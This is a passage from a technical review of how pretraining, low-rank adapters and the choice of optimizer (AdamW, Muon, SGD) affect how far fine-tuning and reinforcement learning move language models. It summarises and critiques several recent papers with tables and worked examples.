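Overly large training steps probably explain most of the 20- or 30-point losses that made SFT look destructive. Sampling from the model probably explains part of the smaller gap that remains after tuning, and why a wider range of settings works. The advantage of sampling should be greatest when the demonstrations are very unlike what the model would write, because SFT then has a distant target even at a low learning rate. A direct test would use the same search over learning rates and batch sizes for SFT and reinforcement learning, and vary only how improbable the demonstrations are under the starting model.

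## The pretrained model as a starting point

How far a model must move to reach a training target depends on what it can already do, most of which comes from pretraining. The starting weights affect how large a change is needed to produce a new behaviour and how much a change of a given size damages old ones. More pretraining seems to reduce the change needed, but it also makes the model easier to damage.

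### Few directions are enough

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how many directions of movement fine-tuning needs. Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights, and suppose there are D of them. Choose a fixed random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and train only the d numbers in z:

θ = θ₀ + P · z

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of random directions, d, with which fine-tuning can reach a set share, usually 90%, of its ordinary performance. Every weight can still change, but only along combinations of those d directions. For RoBERTa, an early language model used to classify text, 200 directions were enough on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. About two-thirds of the pairs in MRPC do match, so answering "yes" every time already achieves part of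 that performance.

The result is still surprising, because nobody chose the 200 directions to suit the task. A random d-dimensional subspace will generally miss the set of good solutions unless that set has at least D − d dimensions. So the task seems to constrain only about 200 combinations of weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension falls during pretraining, and that it tends to be lower in larger models after the same number of pretraining updates.

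Intrinsic dimension counts directions and says nothing about distance. The usual explanation for short distances comes from a theory of very wide networks that researchers developed in the late 2010s. For a small weight change δ, the log-probability of a response is nearly linear in the weights:

ln π(y; θ₀ + δ) ≈ ln π(y; θ₀) + g · δ

where g is the gradient at the starting point. The more weights contribute to an output, the less each one has to move. If a billion weights each have a gradient of 0.001, moving each of them by 10⁻⁶ in the right direction changes the log-probability by a full nat.

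If the linear approximation held throughout training, plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss would find the weights closest to θ₀ that fit the data, because every step would be a combination of the training examples' gradients at θ₀. Training would then favor nearby solutions without needing a penalty, though "nearby" here refers to distance in the weights. Language models are trained with Adam on a different loss, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. In some RLVR runs, straight-line predictions failed badly at step 1,000, which also suggests that the linear approximation can fail within an ordinary run.

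### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) turned the idea of a small set of directions into a standard training method. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γ · B · A

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so together they have 8,192 entries. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model is unchanged when training begins.

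*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. In supervised fine-tuning, high-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning, while low-rank ones learned more slowly once the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

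The adapters had to cover the layers that hold most of the parameters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters of about the same size on the feed-forward layers. Thinking Machines suggests an explanation based on the near-linear theory, in which a small training step on one token changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. The layers with the most parameters contribute most to these dot products, so LoRA behaves like full fine-tuning only if it has adapters on those layers.

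### One bit per episode

Rank 1 may be enough for reinforcement learning because each episode, meaning one response and its reward, provides so little information. A policy-gradient update multiplies the vector S = ∇ln π(response), the direction that makes the response more likely, by the advantage, a single number. The model writes the response before it gets a reward, so S adds no new information about what the reward function favours. All of that information has to come from the advantage, which carries at most log₂ B bits if it has B possible values, or at most one bit for a right-or-wrong reward.

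In the MATH experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 responses to each. That makes 320,000 episodes, which supply about 320,000 bits at roughly one bit per episode. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and according to earlier work on knowledge storage in networks, each can hold about two bits. The adapter can therefore hold nearly 20 times as much information as the run could supply. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, went through 5.3 million episodes. By the same estimate, a low-rank adapter could hold everything it learned from them.

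Demonstrations contain far more information. Language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token, so memorizing a 1,000-token demonstration takes about 1,000 bits. By this estimate, 320 demonstrations contain as much information as the whole MATH run, although much of it is incidental wording.

A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information, and the actual amount depends on how often the starting model succeeds. If the model succeeds half the time, each reward carries a full bit. At a success rate of 1%, a reward carries 0.08 bits on average, and if the model never succeeds, it carries none. Reinforcement learning therefore gets the most information from each reward when pretraining has already made success fairly common.

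The argument applies to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its environment could learn much more from each episode. The argument also doesn't limit how far the model drifts, because it concerns the amount of information about the reward, not the size of the resulting change. Suppose a reward favours answers in French, and the starting model writes French once in a million responses. Choosing between French and English takes one bit, but always answering in French moves the model 13.8 nats from its starting point. The updates also contain S, which varies randomly with the model's responses, so the weights can move a long way for reasons unrelated to the reward.

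### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest adapter that still works. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by

W′ = W + U · Σ · (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) · Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the weight matrix W, and the main experiments use two of them. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share.

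They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and no KL penalty, and compared the results with SFT:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance, and worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute this to what the model has to store under each method. A demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so in SFT the model uses capacity to store all of them. In reinforcement learning, the useful features correlate with the reward, and the rest tend to cancel out as the model samples new responses.

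The 15-point gain on GSM8K probably overstates what the model learned from training 13 parameters. Elsewhere, the paper lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from earlier work, so much of the gain may come from the answer format or some other detail of the test. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.3%, compared with 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196 and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two-thirds of the full gain, though the figures for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models again come from the earlier work.

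Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their peak performance, which fits the 2020 finding about intrinsic dimension. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest the model already has the knowledge it needs and training mainly changes its style, for instance by making its answers longer. All their experiments are on mathematics, and a behaviour the base model lacks could require many more parameters.

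### Why a small adapter can still cause large drift

A model with only 13 trained parameters doesn't necessarily stay close to its pretrained state, because the number of parameters doesn't limit how large each one can become. In TinyLoRA, one trained parameter can also change many layers at once, along the directions in which those layers already stretch their inputs most. Morris and colleagues did not measure how far training moved the model's outputs.

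Changing a single parameter can cause a lot of drift. Suppose training only raises a factor that multiplies all of a model's output scores from 1 to 10. If the model used to choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, it now chooses the first 98% of the time. The reverse KL is 0.43 nats at that token, and 43 nats over a response with 100 such choices. A low-rank LoRA update can also cause a lot of drift, because rank limits the number of directions in a weight change, not its size. In the refusal example from the first section, a change along one direction raised the refusal rate from 1% to 60%, though it was only 0.1% of the size of the matrix.

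### Low rank in place of a KL penalty

Low rank might still limit drift in practice, and several experiments have tested whether it can replace a KL penalty. In an early one, reported in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA 7B with PPO and rank-8 LoRA adapters on the attention layers, about 0.2% of the parameters. Without a penalty, the model won 48.2% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model. It won 46.7% with an ordinary KL penalty, 47.5% with a version of that penalty that never falls below zero, and 49.8% with a penalty based on a different divergence. Sun and colleagues suggested that LoRA itself restrains the model. They called full fine-tuning without a penalty critical for testing this idea, but lacked the hardware to run it.

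Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, ran that comparison on a smaller model. They first trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen instruct models of one to three billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, with ranks from 4 to 128. KL from the starting model grew with rank, and was about ten times larger at rank 64 and above than at rank 16 and below. Accuracy was similar with and without a penalty. For Gemma, they then compared rank 16 with full fine-tuning:

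| Gemma 3 1B | Final reward without a KL penalty | Final reward with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | just under 4.0 | just under 4.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 3.0 |

The rank-16 runs had about a tenth of the KL of full fine-tuning, with or without the penalty. The penalty lowered KL only modestly.

The main problem with this comparison is that all the runs used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate is consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Relative to each method's best rate, the shared rate is therefore lower for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, which could by itself explain much of the difference in drift.

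The adapters may also have stayed close because they learned little. After training, the Qwen models scored 75.6% to 77.6% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 76.0% before training and 87.0% after full fine-tuning on harder problems. The comparison is only suggestive because the two papers may score answers differently.

For a single-layer network, Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper bound on KL that rises with rank. The bound depends on (2√r + √m + √k)², where r is the rank and m and k are the dimensions of the matrix. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, this term grows by only 43% between rank 4 and rank 128. The bound also contains an exponential that could amplify the growth, but the bound doesn't predict the tenfold increase they measured. They present the theory as intuition and the experiments, which used one random seed, as preliminary.

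Another experiment shows that results can depend heavily on the training recipe. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the base version of Qwen 3 8B on very hard mathematics problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. Accuracy was 79% at rank 1 and 73% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Yet full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit, reached 77%. Doubling the batch size, which halved the number of steps, reduced accuracy at rank 64 to 8.7%.

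Kazakov and Javat point out that Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same model at rank 128, and they attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, schedule and number of steps. They didn't measure KL, and some of the failed runs stayed near zero throughout, so failure doesn't necessarily mean the model drifted far. Low rank often goes with stable training, but neither the rank nor the number of trained parameters reliably limits how far a model moves.

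### Longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage

A small change can still harm performance if the model is sensitive to it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same data, tuning the learning rate for each. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on the instruction-following benchmark than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

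The checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, so their learning rates also differed. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on ordinary web text. The same noise raised perplexity more in models trained on more tokens, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

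As pretraining continued, perplexity after adding noise first fell and then rose. Early on, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, but later the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement. The turning point came sooner with more noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, and the turning point came sooner at higher learning rates.

Tuning the learning rate did not always prevent this. When Springer and colleagues chose the rate that worked best on each new task, perplexity on web text eventually got worse with more pretraining for four of six tasks. Performance on the new task itself eventually got worse for two.

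Their theory uses a two-layer linear network that learns features in order of strength. Fine-tuning then moves each learned feature toward its strength in the new task, while features the network hasn't learned stay at zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the pretraining task and 3 in the new one. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, it adds (0 − 1)² = 1 to the pretraining loss, both before and after fine-tuning. If pretraining continues until the network learns it, fine-tuning moves it from 1 to 3, and it then adds (3 − 1)² = 4. In this network, longer pretraining therefore leaves the final model worse at the pretraining task whenever the feature's new strength is more than twice the old one.

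The effect of random noise follows a similar rule. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise can then disturb that feature, which raises the loss in proportion to σ. For weak features, the increase is larger than the reduction. Pretraining learns the weakest features last, so extra pretraining eventually does more harm than good. In the theory, a penalty on distance from the starting model delays this point, but the model also learns less of the new task.

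It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. It didn't appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. Qwen 3 8B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. If the ratio of tokens to parameters determines when the effect appears, many current models are well into the sensitive range, but the experiments don't establish that it does.

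The same training step does more harm to a more sensitive model. Sensitivity can limit how far training moves a model, but only indirectly, because developers who check for lost abilities will choose lower learning rates for models that are easier to damage.

### The pretraining optimizer

Two base models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, can also differ in how much they forget during fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models pretrained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes each update equally large in every direction of a weight matrix. They pretrained nearly 600 models of 30 to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned them in about 29,000 runs, using many learning rates. For each pretrained model, they plotted the best combinations of loss on the new task and loss on pretraining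 data.

The models pretrained with Muon always had lower pretraining loss than those pretrained with AdamW. With little pretraining data, they also gave better combinations after fine-tuning. With more data, the AdamW models gave the better combinations, and larger models reached this crossover sooner. The table gives the number of pretraining tokens per parameter at the crossover.

| Model size | Instructions (Alpaca) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Music (MusicPile) | Mathematics questions (StackMathQA) |
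|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60M | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100M | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300M | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600M | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The extra forgetting came from the pretrained weights, not from a fine-tuning optimizer that suited one model better than another. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning 60-million-parameter models on GSM8K with both Muon and AdamW. The choice made little difference for models pretrained with Muon. With at least 19.2 billion pretraining tokens, models pretrained and fine-tuned with AdamW beat Muon-pretrained models fine-tuned with either optimizer.

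Tests with random noise support this. Li and colleagues added noise in proportion to the size of each weight matrix, and the Muon models' loss rose more than the AdamW models' at every model size and amount of pretraining data. It typically took about 1.4 times as much noise to raise the AdamW models' loss by the same amount. The gap grew with more pretraining data, which explains the crossover. With little data, the Muon models' lower initial loss outweighed their greater sensitivity.

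Replaying pretraining data and penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for pretraining each reduced forgetting in both kinds of model. Each method also sometimes delayed the point at which the AdamW models pulled ahead, in some cases from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models still did better on all four datasets, apart from one reversal at the largest budget.

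Li and colleagues propose that a robust model scores the correct next token far above the wrong ones, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. If the correct token's score is 12 points above the average wrong one and the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 3, the ratio is 4. Across 72 models, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of noise a model could tolerate. The ratio doesn't fully explain the difference between the optimizers, because with little pretraining data, the Muon models had the higher ratio but were more sensitive to noise.

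The supporting theorem compares Muon with plain gradient descent over a single training step in a simple linear memory. When Li and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a one-step version of AdamW, AdamW's ratio stayed below Muon's at every data budget they tried. The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theory, but they only cover models up to 600 million parameters. Developers have used Muon or its variants to pretrain much larger models, including Kimi K2, but it is unknown whether those models are unusually easy to damage.

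All of these sensitivity tests used random noise or supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, Kazakov and Javat tentatively suggest that the best kind of adapter depends on how much pretraining a model has had. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, each pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, scored below 4% on the hard mathematics problems with every adapter tested. Qwen 3 8B, pretrained on 36 trillion, reached 84% with its best adapters. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that the three models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and data. The low scores may have a simpler explanation. Based on the count of bits per episode, a model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no information from its rewards, whichever adapter it uses.

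## The choice of optimizer

The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the weights can move, but the optimizer determines the direction. The size of a change to a weight matrix can be measured in several ways, and each optimizer keeps a different measure small. Two optimizers can therefore train a model to do the same task through very different weight changes, and the change that is smaller by one measure may be larger by another.

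### The best step of a given length

Let G be the gradient of the loss for one weight matrix and ΔW the step that an optimizer takes. For a small step, the loss changes by about ⟨G, ΔW⟩, the sum of each entry of G times the matching entry of ΔW. A sensible rule is to lower the loss as much as possible with a step no longer than s:

minimize ⟨G, ΔW⟩ subject to ‖ΔW‖ ≤ s

The direction of steepest descent depends on the norm ‖·‖ used to measure the length of a step. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that several well-known optimizers, without their running averages, perform steepest descent, each under its own norm.

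Gradient descent limits the Euclidean length of its step, which for a matrix is the Frobenius norm, so the step is a multiple of −G, where G is the gradient. Adam without its running averages moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This is the best step if the only limit is on how far any single weight can move. Muon limits the largest singular value of the step. If G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, Muon's step is −s · UVᵀ, where s sets the step's size. This keeps the directions in U and V but makes all the singular values equal. Bernstein and Newhouse derive this step for Shampoo, an older optimizer, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) gives the same derivation for Muon.

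Suppose G has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), with singular values 4 and 2. The table scales the three optimizers' steps so that each lowers the loss by 1 in the linear approximation. It leaves out the minus signs.

| Optimizer | Rows of the step | Frobenius norm | Largest entry | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.150, 0.050), (0.050, 0.150) | 0.224 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Adam, no averaging | (0.125, 0.125), (0.125, 0.125) | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
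| Muon | (0.167, 0), (0, 0.167) | 0.236 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Each of the three optimizers takes the shortest step only by its own measure. Adam moves no weight by more than 0.125, but its step is the longest by the other two measures. Muon leaves two weights unchanged and moves the other two further than either of the other optimizers does.

The optimizers also differ in how far they move along each of the two singular directions of G. Gradient descent moves twice as far along the stronger one, in proportion to the singular values. Muon moves equally far along both. Adam's step has only one nonzero singular value, so for this matrix it does not move along the weaker direction.

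Real optimizers only approximate these rules. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that full Adam also takes the best step under a norm, but this norm weights each parameter by √v/|m|, so it changes at every step. Describing Adam as having a limit per weight is therefore a simplification, as it was in the bound on Adam's total travel. Muon also averages its gradients, and it approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

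### Equal fit, different weights

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different weight settings, and the optimizer's norm affects which one it finds. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves this for a single weight matrix trained from zero to map one input to one target. The proof assumes that the step sizes shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit. Sign descent (Adam without averages) then converges to the solution whose largest entry is as small as possible, while Muon without averages converges to the one whose largest singular value is as small as possible.

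A linear model with two weights, both starting at zero, is trained to output 10 on the input (3, 1). Sign descent ends at the weights (2.5, 2.5) and Muon at (3, 1). Both solutions give exactly 10 on the training input, but on a new input of (1, 3), sign descent's solution gives 10 and Muon's gives 6. Ordinary gradient descent would also end at (3, 1), because with one training example the gradient has only one nonzero singular value. With more examples, Muon and gradient descent can also end at different weights.

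The same algebra applies to fine-tuning if one replaces the weights with their change from the pretrained values and the target with the pretrained model's error. Each optimizer then finds the solution nearest to the pretrained weights under its own norm, as plain gradient descent does in the near-linear theory of fine-tuning. The proof covers only a linear model, so evidence about language models has to come from experiments.

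### Reinforcement learning without Adam

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues found in *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) that SGD works about as well as AdamW in RLVR, despite its reputation for training transformers badly. They trained three models with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems for about 270 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, with responses limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

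| Model | AdamW, 3,000 | SGD, 3,000 | AdamW, 8,000 | SGD, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 55.8% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0% | 48.6% | 58.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.2% | 29.4% | 27.6% | 29.6% |

Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the small differences in these averages mean little. The comparison also lacks scores from before training, which would show whether the optimizers tied only because neither taught the model anything. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026), which used almost the same setup, reports a score of 51.2% for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 before training. Mukherjee and colleagues' versions of that model scored 80.2% after training with AdamW and 82.6% with SGD, so both optimizers almost certainly produced large gains.

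SGD did better than AdamW on code, where Qwen3-1.7B's average first-attempt success rate was more than eight points higher with SGD. SGD was 0.6 to 1.5 points behind AdamW after 500 steps on RLVE, a set of synthetic tasks that get harder as the model improves. The two optimizers also gave similar results with PPO in place of GRPO, though the smaller model needed a lower SGD learning rate of 0.01.

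The optimizers differed far more in how many weights they changed. In the Qwen models trained on mathematics, AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and SGD changed between 0.01% and 0.06%. Mukherjee and colleagues give a headline figure of about 0.02% for SGD, although some of their other runs reached 0.46%. They counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 10⁻⁵, and rounding also affects such counts.

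Much of the gap comes from how Adam scales its steps. With Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight crosses the 10⁻⁵ threshold after about ten steps in a consistent direction, however small its gradient. Under SGD at 0.1, the gradients have to add up to 10⁻⁴. Mukherjee and colleagues' measurements from an AdamW run imply that most weights had gradients of around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. If their signs varied at random, 270 such gradients would typically add up to less than 2 × 10⁻⁵, well short of the 10⁻⁴ needed. Results from two other optimizers support this explanation. SGD with momentum, which averages gradients without rescaling them, changed as few weights as plain SGD, while RMSProp, which only rescales them, changed even more than AdamW.

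It is less clear why SGD learns so well in RLVR. Mukherjee and colleagues found that √v, the quantity Adam divides by, had a standard deviation across weights 22 times smaller in RLVR than in SFT. They infer that separate step sizes for each weight are less necessary in RLVR. But the standard deviation would also shrink if all the gradients were smaller, and Adam's effective learning rates in RLVR still spanned about three orders of magnitude.

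They also compared the new gradient with the average of earlier ones, which momentum relies on. At step 50 of an SFT run, the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.997, while in RLVR the cosine was −0.007. Averaging old gradients may therefore help little in RLVR. RLVR training can still follow a nearly straight path, because even a small consistent part of each step adds up.

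None of this shows that SGD keeps a model's behaviour closer to its starting point. Mukherjee and colleagues measured neither KL nor forgetting, and a small weight change can still cause large drift. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that GPT-2 could learn new tasks reasonably well through supervised fine-tuning with SGD, but forgot much more than with AdamW or Muon for the same amount of learning.

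### Changing optimizer after pretraining

Most open models are pretrained with Adam or AdamW, and several 2026 studies examined what happens when developers fine-tune them with Muon. Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-parameter models, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. They also fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA adapters. The table gives perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of its value before, so lower is better.

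| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Adam | Pretrained with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Adam | 0.710 | 0.739 |
| Full, Muon | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.723 | 0.719 |

Under full fine-tuning, each model did better with the optimizer used in its own pretraining. LoRA reduced the gap between the optimizers by 78% for the Adam-pretrained model and by 39% for the other model. For the Adam-pretrained model, though, both optimizers did worse with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the gap narrowed because Adam's results worsened more.

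The results for Llama 2 7B, which Meta pretrained with AdamW, are similar. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, the model solved 61.7% of GSM8K problems with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, it solved 59.6% with either optimizer. Full fine-tuning also caused more forgetting with Muon than with Adam. Average accuracy on five commonsense benchmarks fell from 63.5% to 55.4% with Muon and to 56.8% with Adam. With Muon and LoRA, it fell to 56.9%.

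Qu and colleagues argue that the mismatched optimizer disrupts what the model learned in pretraining, and that LoRA helps by restricting the change. Consistent with this, Muon fell behind again on mathematics at high LoRA ranks. Their measurements of weight distance support the explanation less clearly. Under full fine-tuning of one model, the optimizer that moved the weights further depended on the task. The angle-based distance from the pretrained weights was 5.6 to 7.4 times larger with Muon than with Adam on mathematics and code, but smaller with Muon on commonsense data.

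Liu and colleagues compared the optimizers at equal gains on the new task, which is a better test of forgetting. They ran each optimizer at many learning rates, saved checkpoints during training, and plotted loss on the new task against loss on pretraining text. For GPT-2, the optimizer used in pretraining, whether AdamW or Muon, gave the best trade-off on mathematics, instructions and code. AdamW also gave the best trade-off when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics.

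Liu and colleagues base their explanation on x, the input a layer receives on pretraining text. The damage from a weight change ΔW is roughly proportional to the average of ‖ΔW · x‖². They found that pretraining with AdamW produces sparser inputs (fewer large entries) than pretraining with Muon. If fine-tuning moves no weight by more than s, each output of the layer changes by at most s times the sum of the absolute entries of x. For an input of length 1, that sum is 1 if a single entry is active and 64 if 4,096 entries are equally active. A limit on each weight's change therefore protects a model with sparse inputs much better than one with dense inputs, for which Muon's limit on singular values is more suitable. They prove a general version of this argument, but the proof assumes that the pretraining optimizer gives the inputs exactly the structure that corresponds to its norm, which they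 concede may be slightly too strong.

They also dispute the usual argument for LoRA. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Qu and colleagues had compared methods only at the learning rate that worked best on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues blame this practice for SFT's reputation for forgetting. LoRA can therefore make switching to Muon safer, but a developer may do better still by keeping AdamW and lowering the learning rate.

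### How much of the cost is the learning rate?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining does any harm once the learning rate is right. They pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models with seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon steps, from all AdamW to all Muon, then fine-tuned each model on a broad set of instructions with each of the seven mixtures. This let them separate the effect of matching the optimizers from the effect of each optimizer.

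Using the same optimizer throughout made almost no difference to benchmark scores. Models that used only AdamW scored 0.2 points below what the separate effects predicted, and models that used only Muon scored 0.2 above. When the team continued pretraining on the original kind of data, matched optimizers did better at a shared learning rate, but the advantage vanished after the team tuned the rate for each combination. "Ephemeral" in the title means that tuning removes the disadvantage of switching optimizers. The study doesn't show that disadvantage fading as training goes on.

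Forgetting depended more on the combination. The table shows how much SFT raised the loss on pretraining data, at the same learning rate throughout.

| Pretraining optimizer | SFT with AdamW | SFT with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | +0.49 | +0.73 |
| Muon | +0.36 | +0.38 |

Keeping AdamW for SFT clearly reduced forgetting in the AdamW-pretrained model, while the choice hardly mattered for the Muon-pretrained model. However, SFT with Muon also taught the AdamW-pretrained model more, with an average benchmark score of 17.2% against 15.8%, so the top row doesn't compare forgetting at equal gain. The lower forgetting in the bottom row may not hold at larger scales, since Li and colleagues found that AdamW-pretrained models do better with enough pretraining data.

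The team also fine-tuned six open AdamW-pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters. Muon had the higher average on five, including Llama 2 7B, on which Qu and colleagues had found clearly worse mathematics results with Muon. The team's broad instruction set was much larger than Qu and colleagues' mathematics data, so Muon's disadvantage may depend on the kind and amount of fine-tuning.

### Two optimizers at equal gain

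Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments provide the clearest case of conflicting measures. They trained four models on mathematics with GRPO for 272 steps, using a KL coefficient of 0.001 and the best learning rate for each optimizer. Final accuracy was about the same with AdamW and Muon. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, reached 77.8% on MATH-500 with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon. The table shows the weight changes, averaged over matrices, with AdamW's figure first in each cell.

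| Starting model | Frobenius norm | Largest singular value | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, pretrained with AdamW | 0.070, 0.116 | 0.0195, 0.0060 | 13.0, 359.1 |
| 1.2B, pretrained with Muon | 0.151, 0.511 | 0.0657, 0.0235 | 5.4, 450.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.058, 0.213 | 0.0149, 0.0092 | 16.8, 514.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.074, 0.218 | 0.0174, 0.0083 | 19.0, 656.2 |

The stable rank of a weight change is its squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the change. In the two-by-two example, it is 1 for Adam's step and 2 for Muon's. In these models, AdamW put most of its change into a handful of directions, while Muon spread a larger total over hundreds. Muon moved every model further by Frobenius norm, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7, but AdamW's change had the larger top singular value in every model,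 by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3.

The rank of a weight change depends on how it is measured. Mukherjee and colleagues counted the singular values needed to make up 99% of the change's squared size, and by that count AdamW's changes had a high rank, far above SGD's. AdamW's changes can still have a low stable rank if they consist of a few strong directions and many weak ones, because the weak ones add little to stable rank.

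Comparing the models' outputs gives a third ordering. At the chosen learning rates, forward KL from the starting model was higher with Muon for both Qwen models and the Muon-pretrained 1.2B model, but lower for the AdamW-pretrained 1.2B model. In all four cases, the optimizer with the lower KL had the better average score on six unrelated benchmarks, though most of the differences in score were within the noise between runs.

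Models trained with AdamW drifted further in KL than models trained with Muon at the same learning rate, and Muon's best learning rate was two to four times higher. AdamW's steps were 10% to 40% larger in practice, which isn't enough to explain the extra drift. A plausible reason is that AdamW concentrates its changes in a few directions, which alters the outputs more than Muon's equally large changes spread over many.

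Matching the runs by KL removes most of the difference in forgetting between optimizers. In the 1.2B models, AdamW and Muon caused similar forgetting on instruction data at a given KL, although keeping the pretraining optimizer still slightly reduced forgetting of pretraining data. For the Qwen models, KL didn't predict the loss on general text or chat, so matching by KL is less informative there.

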